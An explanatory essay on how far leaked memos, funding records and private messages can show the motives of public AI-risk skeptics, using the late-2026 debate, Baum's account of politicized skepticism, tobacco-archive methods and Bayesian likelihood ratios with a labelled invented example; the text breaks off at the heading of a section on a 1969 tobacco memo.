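# Whether internal documents can establish motive behind public skepticism about AI risk

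## What a claim about motive says

AI risk skepticism means publicly disputing that artificial intelligence poses severe or catastrophic danger, or that such danger is likely enough to act on. People who take the danger seriously often say that skeptics dispute it for money, and they cite internal strategy memos, funding records and private messages as proof. That is a claim about motive, meaning the goal for which someone speaks or acts. Skeptics make the same kind of claim about people who warn of the danger. "He is doing it for the money" can mean that a man is lying, that he has talked himself into a convenient belief, or only that he stands to gain if others agree with him, and each of these needs different evidence.

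### The dispute in late 2026

The argument intensified in September 2026, after the engineer Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and called for a pause in development. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and giving the government power to block the training or release of models. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presents these proposals alongside the reply of David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant firms can afford to follow but startups cannot.

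Sacks is one of several prominent doubters who otherwise have little in common. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has the most obvious commercial stake. Huang told CBS in September that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, also quotes him explaining why other AI leaders say otherwise. Their claims make no sense to him, so he concludes that they must have ulterior reasons, though he does not know what those are. This inference is weak because people sincerely believe things that make no sense to others, and Huang offered no further evidence that Altman and Amodei do not mean what they say.

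Huang's interest (a stake, financial or otherwise, in a claim being accepted) is plain, since fast AI development sells chips. But it is less one-sided than it looks. Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that tighter security against rogue AI agents would also raise demand for chips, and that Nvidia had just released a product for that purpose. Huang also calls AI safety "paramount".

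Sacks is an official who made his money in technology companies and invests mainly through his firm, Craft Ventures. Fortune (2025) describes a *New York Times* investigation which concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit personally from his White House role. He denies this. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen calls for his resignation, relying on the newspaper's count of at least 449 stakes he kept in companies with ties to AI. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a critic who called his ethics waivers a "sham", and reports that dozens of friends in the industry defended him. This evidence shows that Sacks might gain from policy, but leaves open whether he privately thinks AI is dangerous. His public position has been consistent during the autumn. He said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's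 up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). President Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Researchers are another group, although they are not clearly separate from the companies. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview with Forlini (2026), LeCun blamed recent incidents with runaway AI agents on leaky, badly designed test environments. He thinks Amodei is "deluded", which is quite different from Huang's charge because it implies that Amodei believes what he says.

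Other skeptics want the AI companies to have less money and power. Gary Marcus, for example, has criticised the industry for years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but insists that AI already does harm. He accepts that many people inside the labs believe their own warnings, and quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also thinks that years of such talk have made the leading companies richer. It is hard to see how a wish to protect AI profits could motivate Marcus, so an accusation that fits a chip executive does not apply to him.

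### Four questions about one statement

Suppose someone answers Huang's 0% with "he's just selling chips". The reply runs together four questions:

- Belief: does Huang think the chance is zero?
- Cause: if he does, what led him to think so?
- Voicing: why did he say it on national television?
- Truth: is the chance zero, or close to it?

On belief, there is some evidence outside the interview. The journalist Garrison Lovely gathered older remarks by technology executives in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in December 2024. Among them is a 2023 magazine profile in which Huang said he had never worried about the technology, not once. So he did not invent his lack of worry for the 2026 debate. (Nvidia was already profiting from the boom in 2023, so the remark does not take us back to a time before the interest existed.)

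Huang's wording has changed, though. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that a few weeks before the CBS interview Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, and had called apocalyptic predictions unscientific without putting a number on them. Dina treats the change as a hardening, and it may be one. But Dina was working from an excerpt, and in remarks that Hong reported after the full broadcast, Huang called safety concerns legitimate and said the industry should go no faster than it should. A person can also consistently believe that the world will survive 2030 and that a lab that has lost control of its systems should stop. The change is therefore poor evidence that Huang disbelieves what he says, and somewhat better evidence that "0%" overstates a milder view.

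The public has only Huang's own account of why he is confident, which is that he knows how the technology works. That may be the real reason, but people are not always good judges of where their confidence comes from. His company grew about eightfold in value during the first two years of the AI boom, which would have given him reason to find reassuring arguments persuasive.

The question of voicing is easier here than in most cases because Huang states a goal openly. He wants governments to regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm, and he warns against letting talk of doomsday excuse AI companies from existing law. His public statements already show that he hopes to influence lawmakers. A leaked memo might show whether he also has an unstated goal, in which case the stated reason would be a pretext.

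Whether AI ends the world depends on what the systems can do, what people do with them and how well the safeguards work. Nvidia's sales and Huang's state of mind are not direct evidence about that.

### Why motive does not settle truth, and when it still matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. A landlord has a reason to say the roof is sound, but it may still be sound. Lovely, who takes the danger of AI seriously and thinks many executives are compromised, says that conflicts of interest are not discrediting on their own and that people should weigh arguments on their merits. If a leaked message proved that a well-known skeptic privately feared AI, it would prove the skeptic a hypocrite, but it would add to the case for danger only to the extent that the person's private opinion is evidence of it.

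The advice to look only at the merits does not help a listener who cannot examine them. Much of what people believe about AI rests on testimony, which is informative to the extent that the speaker would have said something different had the facts been different. If an executive would call AI safe regardless of the facts, the statement is no evidence either way, and the right response is to keep whatever view one held before hearing it. People often conclude instead that AI must be dangerous, which is the genetic fallacy in reverse.

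Motive matters more for some claims than for others. LeCun says the labs built leaky test environments. Outside engineers could check that against the incident reports, so his reasons for saying it matter little. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders cannot examine those models and have to decide how far to trust the employees, so it is reasonable to ask what the employees might want.

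Many of the people who know most about AI have a stake in it. Seth Baum, a risk researcher, compared this to having the agronomists who grow tobacco also study whether it causes cancer. Discounting everyone with a stake would leave few people who know how the systems work.

### Three rival hypotheses

When someone with an interest in a claim asserts it, there are three main ways to explain the assertion.

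- Insincere: the speaker does not believe the claim and makes it for some other end.
- Sincere and independent of interest: the speaker believes the claim, and would believe it just as firmly without the stake.
- Sincere but interested: the speaker believes the claim, but an interest helped to produce the belief, to keep it going or to amplify it.

Public accusations nearly always allege insincerity, and defenders nearly always answer that the speaker honestly believes what they say. That answer does not rebut the charge that the speaker's interests shaped a sincere belief. A venture capitalist may have started out unsure about AI risk, spent ten years among people whose fortunes depended on rapid progress, read mostly what they read, and become entirely convinced that the danger is a fantasy. A search of that person's private messages would turn up no confession, because the interest influenced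 them as they formed the belief, and they now hold it sincerely.

People can also be skeptical of AI risk without any vested interest being involved. In surveys, researchers disagree widely about the danger, including many with no company to protect, so many people evidently reach skeptical views by ordinary thinking. A vested interest can also amplify a belief without shaping the views of the people who express it. If wealthy backers find people who already doubt the danger and pay to publicize their views, every speaker may be independent, but the public will still hear far more doubt than it otherwise would.

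Each hypothesis applies to a particular statement, so different hypotheses can explain different statements by the same person in one interview. Someone might sincerely think catastrophe is unlikely but call it "impossible" because that sounds better on television. According to Coxon, lab executives do the opposite and tone down their fears for the press to sound sensible.

Motives are also often mixed. Lovely retells an episode from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Elon Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought along some of the company's researchers, including LeCun. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to get the impression that companies like his would do the world harm. Two years later an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and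 he answered "more hysterical". The 2014 episode is good evidence of why Zuckerberg cared what the public heard, but it reveals little about whether he believed his answer, because someone who thinks a fear is hysterical also has good reason to keep it away from lawmakers who might act on it.

It is more useful to ask what a speaker would have said without a stake in the matter than to ask which motive was the real one. If Zuckerberg had owned no technology company, he might well still have thought the fear hysterical but not have arranged a meeting about it.

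### Baum's account of politicized skepticism

In 2018, Baum asked whether anyone was using doubt about the risk from superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, as a political tool. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, summarises his argument in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. He distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding of the topic, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else. He adds that the boundary is not always clear and that one statement may serve both purposes.

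This distinction concerns why people voice skepticism, whether or not they believe it. A scientist who is sure that AI is harmless, and who writes newspaper columns to stop a law she thinks foolish, is pursuing an outcome other than understanding. By Baum's definition her skepticism is politicized, though she is sincere and may be right. "Politicized" is therefore a weaker accusation than it sounds. Baum allows that skepticism about superintelligence could be correct, and that politicized skepticism could even do good by heading off a counterproductive regulation. Applied to warnings about AI, the same definition would cover most public ones, including Amodei's essays asking Congress for legislation.

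Baum suspected three sources. The first was academics protecting the reputation and funding of their field. AI researchers had made grand promises in the early decades that failed, and after a critical British report in 1973 the national research council slashed its support. A researcher who remembered such episodes might play down superintelligence to avoid another round of hype and disappointment. The second was public intellectuals defending a larger story about the world, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker. Baum considered Pinker's doubts about AI risk poorly informed and suspiciously well suited to his narrative of human progress. The third was corporate leaders hoping to avoid regulation, and Baum mentioned Zuckerberg and Google's Eric Schmidt.

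The evidence for these suspicions is weak, as Baum acknowledges. He writes that, as far as he knows, Pinker's motivations are not documented. For Zuckerberg, he cites an observer's guess about commercial motives and grants that it may be conjecture. The history of funding cuts shows that the academics' interest was real, but doesn't connect it to what any given researcher believed or said. In each case, Baum identifies a plausible interest and a statement that serves it, but has no document showing that the interest motivated the statement.

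In 2018, Baum concluded that skepticism about AI risk was only slightly politicized, far less than had happened with tobacco or climate change. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns and for the most part did not attack the scholars who disagreed with them. It was still unclear then whether advanced AI would make much money. Baum named profitability as the factor to watch, because companies had tended to politicize doubt when regulation threatened their profits. By 2026 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, donors were paying for campaigns on both sides of the AI debate, and officials were calling their opponents a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Baum's categories are still useful, but his finding can no longer be relied on to describe the debate.

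### Where the tobacco comparison breaks down

Baum's model was the tobacco industry, and most people who accuse AI skeptics of bad faith have it in mind too. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the science directly. A later industry memo described this approach with notorious frankness. The people denying the danger were the people who made the product, so an outsider who knew only who profited from cigarettes could have guessed which side each party would take.

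The guess fails for AI because several of the companies with the most to gain are warning about its risks. Some critics conclude that the warnings are themselves a self-serving strategy. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, starts from the Plaza meeting in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He argues that AI executives talk up future catastrophe to draw attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made. His evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models but did not observe one themselves. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the language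 of existential risk and praising voluntary rules, and some months later, he writes, she was pushing to water down the Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but it fits sincere belief about as well. Someone who feared both AI and a rival building it first might sign the letter and keep working. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have a document showing intent. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting in 2023 but thinks it more likely that executives simply noticed how well the story worked. In that case, the warnings would be opportunistic, but they could still be true and even sincere.

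The charge also comes from the political right. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, described Anthropic's stock market listing in November as the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fear and shape regulation to its advantage. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight just when they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance or military use. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

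The accusers agree that the warnings are self-serving but disagree about how. Kayser-Bril says they help companies escape regulation. Sacks thinks the companies want regulation, because it will crush smaller competitors. Huang told CBS that the companies are really asking for relief from existing laws. Marcus believes that each new warning brings in more investment, while LeCun calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. These accounts cannot all be right, and some predict opposite behaviour, so an accusation can be tested only once the accuser says which benefit the speaker is after. A company trying to avoid binding rules would not be expected to ask Congress for power to block its own releases, as Amodei did in November. It might well warn in general terms and then fight a specific bill, as OpenAI did with California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024.

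Lovely ran such a test. He reasoned that if the story of AI doom served the technology industry, the industry's richest leaders should be telling it. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, so he reviewed their leaders' public statements. Musk was the only current head of one of these firms to say explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on television, he called for regulation and did not address the question. Sundar Pichai of Google was harder to classify because he had once named loss of human control as a downside. Lovely found no statement on the subject from the head of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

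This counts against the broad theory that Big Tech as a whole invented the fear of extinction. It does not count against the narrower charge against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose business differs from Amazon's or Apple's and who might profit from rules that would only inconvenience a larger firm. The reassuring statements Lovely collected are compatible with all three hypotheses about the people who made them.

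Lovely also followed individuals over time, which tells us more. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely's main explanation was pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as OpenAI came closer to making money, though he allowed that Altman's views might really have changed. By 2026 OpenAI was richer still, and Altman was warning again that a system beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. This time critics attributed the warnings to the company's need to raise money. If commercial pressure can explain both Altman's silence in 2024 and his alarm in 2026, then knowing he was under it does not reveal what he believed in either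 year.

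## How to weigh a document as evidence of motive

A memo or message is evidence of a motive only to the extent that it would probably not exist, or would read differently, if the speaker had some other motive. The same test applies to the commercial pressure on Altman. Applying it to a document means first finding out what the document is, then doing a little arithmetic.

### Who wrote it, for whom, and what happened next

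Suppose a newspaper publishes a two-page memo from the files of a trade association for AI companies. Its author recommends that members "stress the uncertainty" whenever a lawmaker brings up catastrophic risk. Critics seize on the line as proof that a computer science professor who often speaks at the association's events is a paid mouthpiece. (The association, the memo and the professor are all invented.)

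A historian would first ask whether the memo is genuine. A letterhead is easy to fake, so it helps to find a second copy in someone else's files, or a reply. Historians have made such checks for centuries, and researchers who study the tobacco industry's internal papers, which lawsuits made public in the 1990s, have published guidance on handling corporate archives. Lawyers stamp a serial number, called a Bates number, on each page they hand over in a lawsuit. For *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, researchers also looked up the papers with adjacent numbers. Those papers may come from the same folder, so they can show whether a document belongs where someone claims to have found it.

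Authorship is often harder to establish than authenticity. WHO's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002), a manual for people searching those archives, reproduces a suggestion for flavouring tobacco with root beer or fruit juice, which young people like and their parents reject. The manual credits it to "British American Tobacco, anonymous, no date". The passage is damaging, but without a name or a date nobody can tell whether it came from an executive with a budget or a trainee brainstorming. The archives also hold papers by outside law firms, advertisers and public relations agencies. A consultant seeking a contract has a reason to tell a company it needs an aggressive campaign, so a pitch in the company's files may be better evidence of the consultant's motives than of the company's.

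An internal document is not always candid, because employees write to please a boss or to protect themselves if something goes wrong. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris, followed up ambiguous documents with new searches on the people and projects they mentioned, and excluded content that could not be verified. For the invented memo, that would mean looking for the author's other work, an invoice for the campaign and the minutes of any meeting that discussed it.

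Drafts need special care because notes and edits can change what they show about motive. In the study of the Institute of Medicine report, the researchers discarded exact duplicates but kept both versions of a paper if one had handwritten notes or tracked changes. If the association's director had written "absolutely not" beside the line about uncertainty in its memo, the memo would be evidence that the association had rejected the plan. Deletions are harder to interpret, because the person who struck out a sentence may have thought it false, or true but embarrassing.

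The last question is whether anyone acted on the document, since organisations file and forget many proposals. Signs of adoption include a budget, a staff member assigned to carry out the plan, and speeches that repeat its wording. Without such signs, the document is evidence of little more than its author's aim.

### What a writer is doing, and why

Even a genuine, adopted plan does not fully establish motive. In his 1972 essay "Motives, Intentions and the Interpretation of Texts", the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner distinguished a writer's motive from the writer's intention in writing. The motive comes before the text and leads the writer to produce it. The intention is what the writer is doing in the text, such as attacking or mocking a rival's position. A reader who knows the debates of the time can often work out the intention from the text itself, but establishing the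 motive usually requires other evidence.

*Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* (Skinner, 2021) adapts an example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. A policeman tells a skater on a pond that part of the ice is very thin. Any English speaker knows what the words mean, but to understand the episode one must also see what the policeman is doing in saying them, which may well be warning the skater. His motive for the warning is a separate question. He may care about the skater, or he may want to avoid the paperwork after a drowning. Neither motive would change the warning or the thickness of the ice.

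Skinner told La Vie des idées that we can ask of any utterance what the speaker or writer is doing in making it. The memo's author is recommending a message, and members who follow the advice are trying to make lawmakers hesitate. A careful reader can establish both points from the memo and from what members later said. But members might want lawmakers to hesitate because a law would cost them money, because they think the law is foolish, or both.

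A motive is a goal, and people often pursue one goal to reach another. A group's members may want to raise doubts so that lawmakers will hesitate and a bill will fail, and they want the bill to fail for some further reason. An accusation of greed is about that ultimate goal, but strategy papers tend to state only the more immediate ones, because everyone involved takes the ultimate goal for granted.

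Sometimes an author states the larger purpose, but that does not necessarily establish the motive. *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, an essay on Skinner's method, observes that professed intentions can be genuine motives or rationalisations that make a course of action look legitimate. People rationalise to colleagues as well as to the public, so an employee who writes that the campaign will "protect innovation" may be giving the real reason or one that makes everybody feel comfortable about the work.

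### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. If one explanation is four times as probable as another, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. Write A and B for two rival hypotheses and E for a piece of evidence. Then:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if A is true as it is if B is true. If the ratio is 1, the document leaves the odds unchanged, even if its contents are shocking.

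In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), Fairfield and Charman, a political scientist and a physicist, show how to use the rule on interviews and archives. (Process tracing means explaining a single case by checking rival explanations against detailed evidence.) They tell researchers to take each hypothesis in turn, imagine a world where it is true, and ask how surprising the evidence would be there. The rival hypotheses have to be specific. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only alternative killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. "Someone else did it" is too vague to give the glove any particular probability. "The professor is not lying" is too vague in the same way, because it covers both independent belief and belief shaped by an interest.

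Fairfield and Charman's main case is a Chilean reform of 2005 that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president publicly challenged it to live up to its own campaign talk about inequality. Two rival explanations were that Chile's party system encourages consensus and that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less at stake than before. Informants from the governing coalition said that it had considered ending the subsidy several times before and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable on Fairfield's explanation than on the consensus theory, since the same party system had produced no consensus earlier. They judged it only about twice as probable on Fairfield's explanation as on the theory about lower stakes, so it did little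 to rule that theory out.

They also recommend treating the evidence as "this source stated X" rather than as X itself. A president's adviser might say that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public, but the adviser would have good reason to say the same if the real cause was bribery. How far to trust a source therefore depends partly on which hypothesis is true, so nobody can settle it beforehand with a general reliability rating. The same applies to a private message in which one executive reports what another "really thinks".

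Many researchers use four named tests instead of numbers. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera introduced them in 1997, and Andrew Bennett restated them as necessary and sufficient conditions in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (Spring 2014).

A hypothesis has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. If the association's money turned the professor into a skeptic, the money must have arrived before the skepticism. If the professor was publishing the same doubts five years before the first payment, that claim fails, though the money might still have sustained the belief or bought it a bigger audience. Passing a smoking-gun test establishes a hypothesis, but failing one weakens it only slightly. A message in which the professor tells a close friend, "I'm terrified of this stuff, but they pay me to say otherwise," would be a smoking gun for insincerity. Most insincere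 people never write such a message, so its absence does not show that the professor is sincere.

A straw-in-the-wind test shifts opinion slightly, as when the professor starts using the association's favourite phrases. A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and rules out the rest, but it is hard to think of one for motive. If the professor had kept dated private forecasts throughout the period and bet serious money on them, that might settle whether the public statements were sincere, but not whether an interest had helped produce the beliefs.

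Mahoney warns that when there is considerable doubt about a hoop test or a smoking-gun test, it becomes a straw in the wind. This must happen often with private messages, because the recipient may know that the sender was joking when an outside reader does not. Fairfield and Charman would drop these labels, since evidence supports a hypothesis by degrees. They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, which is roughly where they suggest calling evidence decisive. In one published illustration of a smoking gun, the evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. That is a ratio of 4, or about 6 decibels, which is far below the level they suggest calling decisive.

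### A worked example

Three rival hypotheses apply to the professor, as to any speaker with a stake in the matter: the professor is insincere, the belief is sincere and independent of that stake, or the belief is sincere but influenced by it. The figures that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works, not to estimate how many skeptics are lying.

A reader starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The reader then finds a record of industry funding, learns that the memo about stressing uncertainty went to the professor, and sees a private message in which the professor admits that the risk is real.

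| | Insincere | Independent | Interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of the funding | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Probability after the funding | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of the memo | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the memo | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of the admission | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability after the admission | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

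Multiplying each starting probability by the likelihood beneath it gives 0.06, 0.075 and 0.24, which add up to 0.375. Dividing each by 0.375 makes them sum to 1 again and gives the row after the funding. The later rows repeat the procedure, starting from the latest probabilities.

Once the funding is known, the probability that the professor's belief is independent falls from 0.50 to 0.20. But the funding is equally probable under the other two hypotheses, so it doesn't help choose between them. The odds of "insincere" against "interested" start at 1 to 4 and stay there after both the funding and the memo. More payments and memos of the same sort would not change them. An accuser who concludes from a file of such papers that the professor is lying has mistaken evidence of an interest's influence for evidence of disbelief. Only the admission separates the two hypotheses. It is 15 times more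 probable if the professor is insincere than if the professor is sincere but interested, so it turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 15 to 4.

The likelihoods are open to argument. The figure of 0.15 depends on few independent skeptics getting industry money. If funders are good at finding people who already agree with them, it should be higher, and at 0.60 the funding would be no evidence of motive. The admission might also be less clear than it first looked. A sincere skeptic could easily write "Some days I wonder if they're right." If that message were only twice as probable from an insincere professor as from an interested one, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and insincerity would still be less likely than interested belief. The starting odds matter too. Someone who began at 1:20 would still think insincerity slightly less likely than interested belief, at 3:4, even after the clear admission.

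The table also rests on the assumption that the three items are independent given each hypothesis. If we suppose, say, that the professor is insincere, learning about the funding should then tell us nothing more about whether the memo or the admission will turn up. In practice, it often does tell us more. If the association automatically sent the memo to everyone it funded, the memo's likelihood, given the funding, would be close to 1 on every hypothesis, so the probabilities should stay at 0.16, 0.20 and 0.64. Fairfield and Charman give the case of an informant whose story matches an earlier newspaper article. The informant may have read the article, so the match may not be corroboration. Their general rule is to judge each new item in light of all the items already counted.

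The hypotheses must also exclude one another, but motives mix. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat each mixture as a separate hypothesis. For presidents who broke promises on economic policy, they list five, ranging from a predominant desire to serve voters, through an even mixture, to a predominant desire for corrupt gains. They admit it is hard to say exactly where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) return to mutual exclusivity in *Understanding Bayesianism*, in response to doubts about the method. The professor's case has the same difficulty because almost everyone's beliefs owe something to their circumstances. A reader has to decide how much influence makes a belief "interested" before assigning that hypothesis a probability.

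Fairfield and Charman do not think scholars should do all this for every case. The figures are partly arbitrary and can make a hunch look more precise than it is. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They found that a day or two of training was not enough, and that students' reasoning could get worse before it improved. They see more value in using the method to find exactly where people disagree. Two people who argue about whether the professor is a liar may discover that they agree about every document and differ only in how common they thought lying was beforehand.

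### How the document reached the reader

Internal documents reach the reader only after people have chosen which ones to write, keep, release and quote. This process, called document selection, can change how much a document counts as evidence.

Many internal papers become public through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. In the Minnesota tobacco case, according to WHO, the state used about 2,000 documents at trial, while the collection that became public in 1998 held some six million. The state's lawyers chose that one in 3,000 to help win the case. The companies' lawyers had selected in the opposite direction, by trying to withhold papers as confidential legal advice. Other researchers could check whether the 2,000 were typical because the rest of the collection later became public, but outsiders can't do that with a leak of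 five screenshots.

Documents are selected again after they become public. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) is an issue of a newsletter that reprints messages from court filings, including those in Musk v. Altman. The issue advertises a collection of more than 250 documents as a way to learn how company leaders really think. Subscribers see messages that lawyers thought useful and an editor then thought interesting. Scholars also have to select. The first keyword searches for the Philip Morris study returned more than 40,000 results. When a search returns a large number of papers, researchers typically review the first 50 to 350, according to *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants of Breast Cancer*.

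The larger an archive is, the more likely it is to contain a damning line by chance. Suppose each message a sincere executive writes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including something that looks terrible out of context, such as "let's keep the scary stuff out of it". If an opponent searches 100,000 of the executive's messages, the probability of finding at least one such line is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 0.63. With a million messages, it is more than 0.9999.

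A quotation is much weaker evidence of motive if someone searched a large archive to find it. Suppose a sincere executive writes a damaging line once in every 100,000 messages on average, and an insincere one does so ten times as often. If someone picked a single message at random and it contained such a line, the likelihood ratio would be 10. But if someone searches all 100,000 messages and reports only that there is at least one such line, the probability of that report is 0.63 for the sincere executive and almost 1 for the insincere one, so the ratio is about 1.6.

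A full count is far more informative and may reverse the conclusion. The insincere executive's archive should contain about ten such lines and the sincere executive's about one. If a complete search finds exactly one, that favours sincerity by roughly 800 to 1. The count favours insincerity only if it reaches four. Real messages are less regular, because bad lines cluster in bad weeks and an insincere person may be careful about what they write. Still, anyone who quotes a line from a large archive ought to say how many messages they searched and how many similar lines they found.

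Careful people cause the opposite error. An executive who expects lawsuits will discuss delicate matters by telephone, or not at all, so an archive may hold nothing incriminating even if the accusation is true. Finding nothing counts more strongly against the accusation when an incriminating document would probably have turned up if the accusation were true. In the worked example, an insincere professor had a 0.30 chance of leaving an admission. Had the search found none, the probability of insincerity would have fallen only from 0.17 to 0.13. A different professor might confide everything to one friend by email, and all the emails might survive. If such a professor, when insincere, had a 0.90 chance of leaving an admission, finding none would move the odds of "insincere" against "interested" from 1:4 to about 1:39.

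The absence of any record of a private thought is strong evidence that the person never had it only if four things are all likely: the person would have written it down, the document would have survived, it would have been released, and the searcher would have recognised it. If each has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the chance of finding a record of a thought the person did have is only about 0.41, so finding none is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence where people write frankly about other sensitive subjects. If two executives exchange messages for years about lawsuits and their contempt for the board but never mention a private fear of AI, they probably do not have much of one.

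Deliberate destruction of documents complicates this further. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reconstructs the history of the industry's international bodies from about 1,000 documents. It concludes that its account probably understates the extent of those bodies' activities, because the companies had a history of destroying papers. This is reasonable if the companies destroyed the most damaging papers first. It would not follow from a routine policy of deleting all email after 90 days, because that would remove innocent explanations too.

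### From the organisation to the person

In a variation on the professor example, the memo never leaves the association's office. The association adopts the plan, pays for it and carries it out, so its papers are good evidence that it wanted to slow down a law. They are hardly evidence about the professor, because the association would have written the same memo whether the professor was lying or sincere. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses about the professor is therefore close to 1. In the worked example, the memo was some evidence about the professor only because it went to the professor personally.

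A campaign run purely for money can still use only honest speakers, if its managers recruit people who already doubt that AI is dangerous. This may work better than recruiting people who would have to lie, since sincere people are more convincing and have no secret to leak.

An organisation's motive can also be hard to establish. Suppose three directors vote for the campaign. One thinks the proposed law would do real harm, another is worried about a bonus, and the third has not read the papers and votes with the chair. The minutes record a unanimous decision and perhaps an official reason. The organisation can be said to have an aim, because it has chosen a goal and assigned money and staff to it. But it may be that none of the directors supports that aim for the reason in the minutes, and a journalist who says all three were worried about a bonus will be wrong about two of them.

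If an engineer at an AI company writes to a colleague that "we all know this is dangerous", the message is good evidence of the engineer's own opinion. It is weaker evidence of what the chief executive thinks, since the chief executive may never have heard the warning or may have disagreed with it. The link would be stronger if the warning appeared in a report that the chief executive received, and preferably replied to. Similarly, an organisation's plan is better evidence of a speaker's motive if there are signs that the speaker knew of the plan and changed course because of it. If a professor's lectures put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten until a memo describing the plan arrived, and the professor then began telling lawmakers that nobody could possibly know, the timing would be much stronger evidence than the memo alone.

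## Strategy memos and campaign plans

A strategy memo is an internal paper that proposes what an organisation should say or do, to whom, and why. Such memos tend to be blunt about audiences and messages, which is why accusers like to quote them. The two best-known examples come from the tobacco and oil industries, and both are more ambiguous than their most famous lines suggest.

### The 1969 tobacco memo

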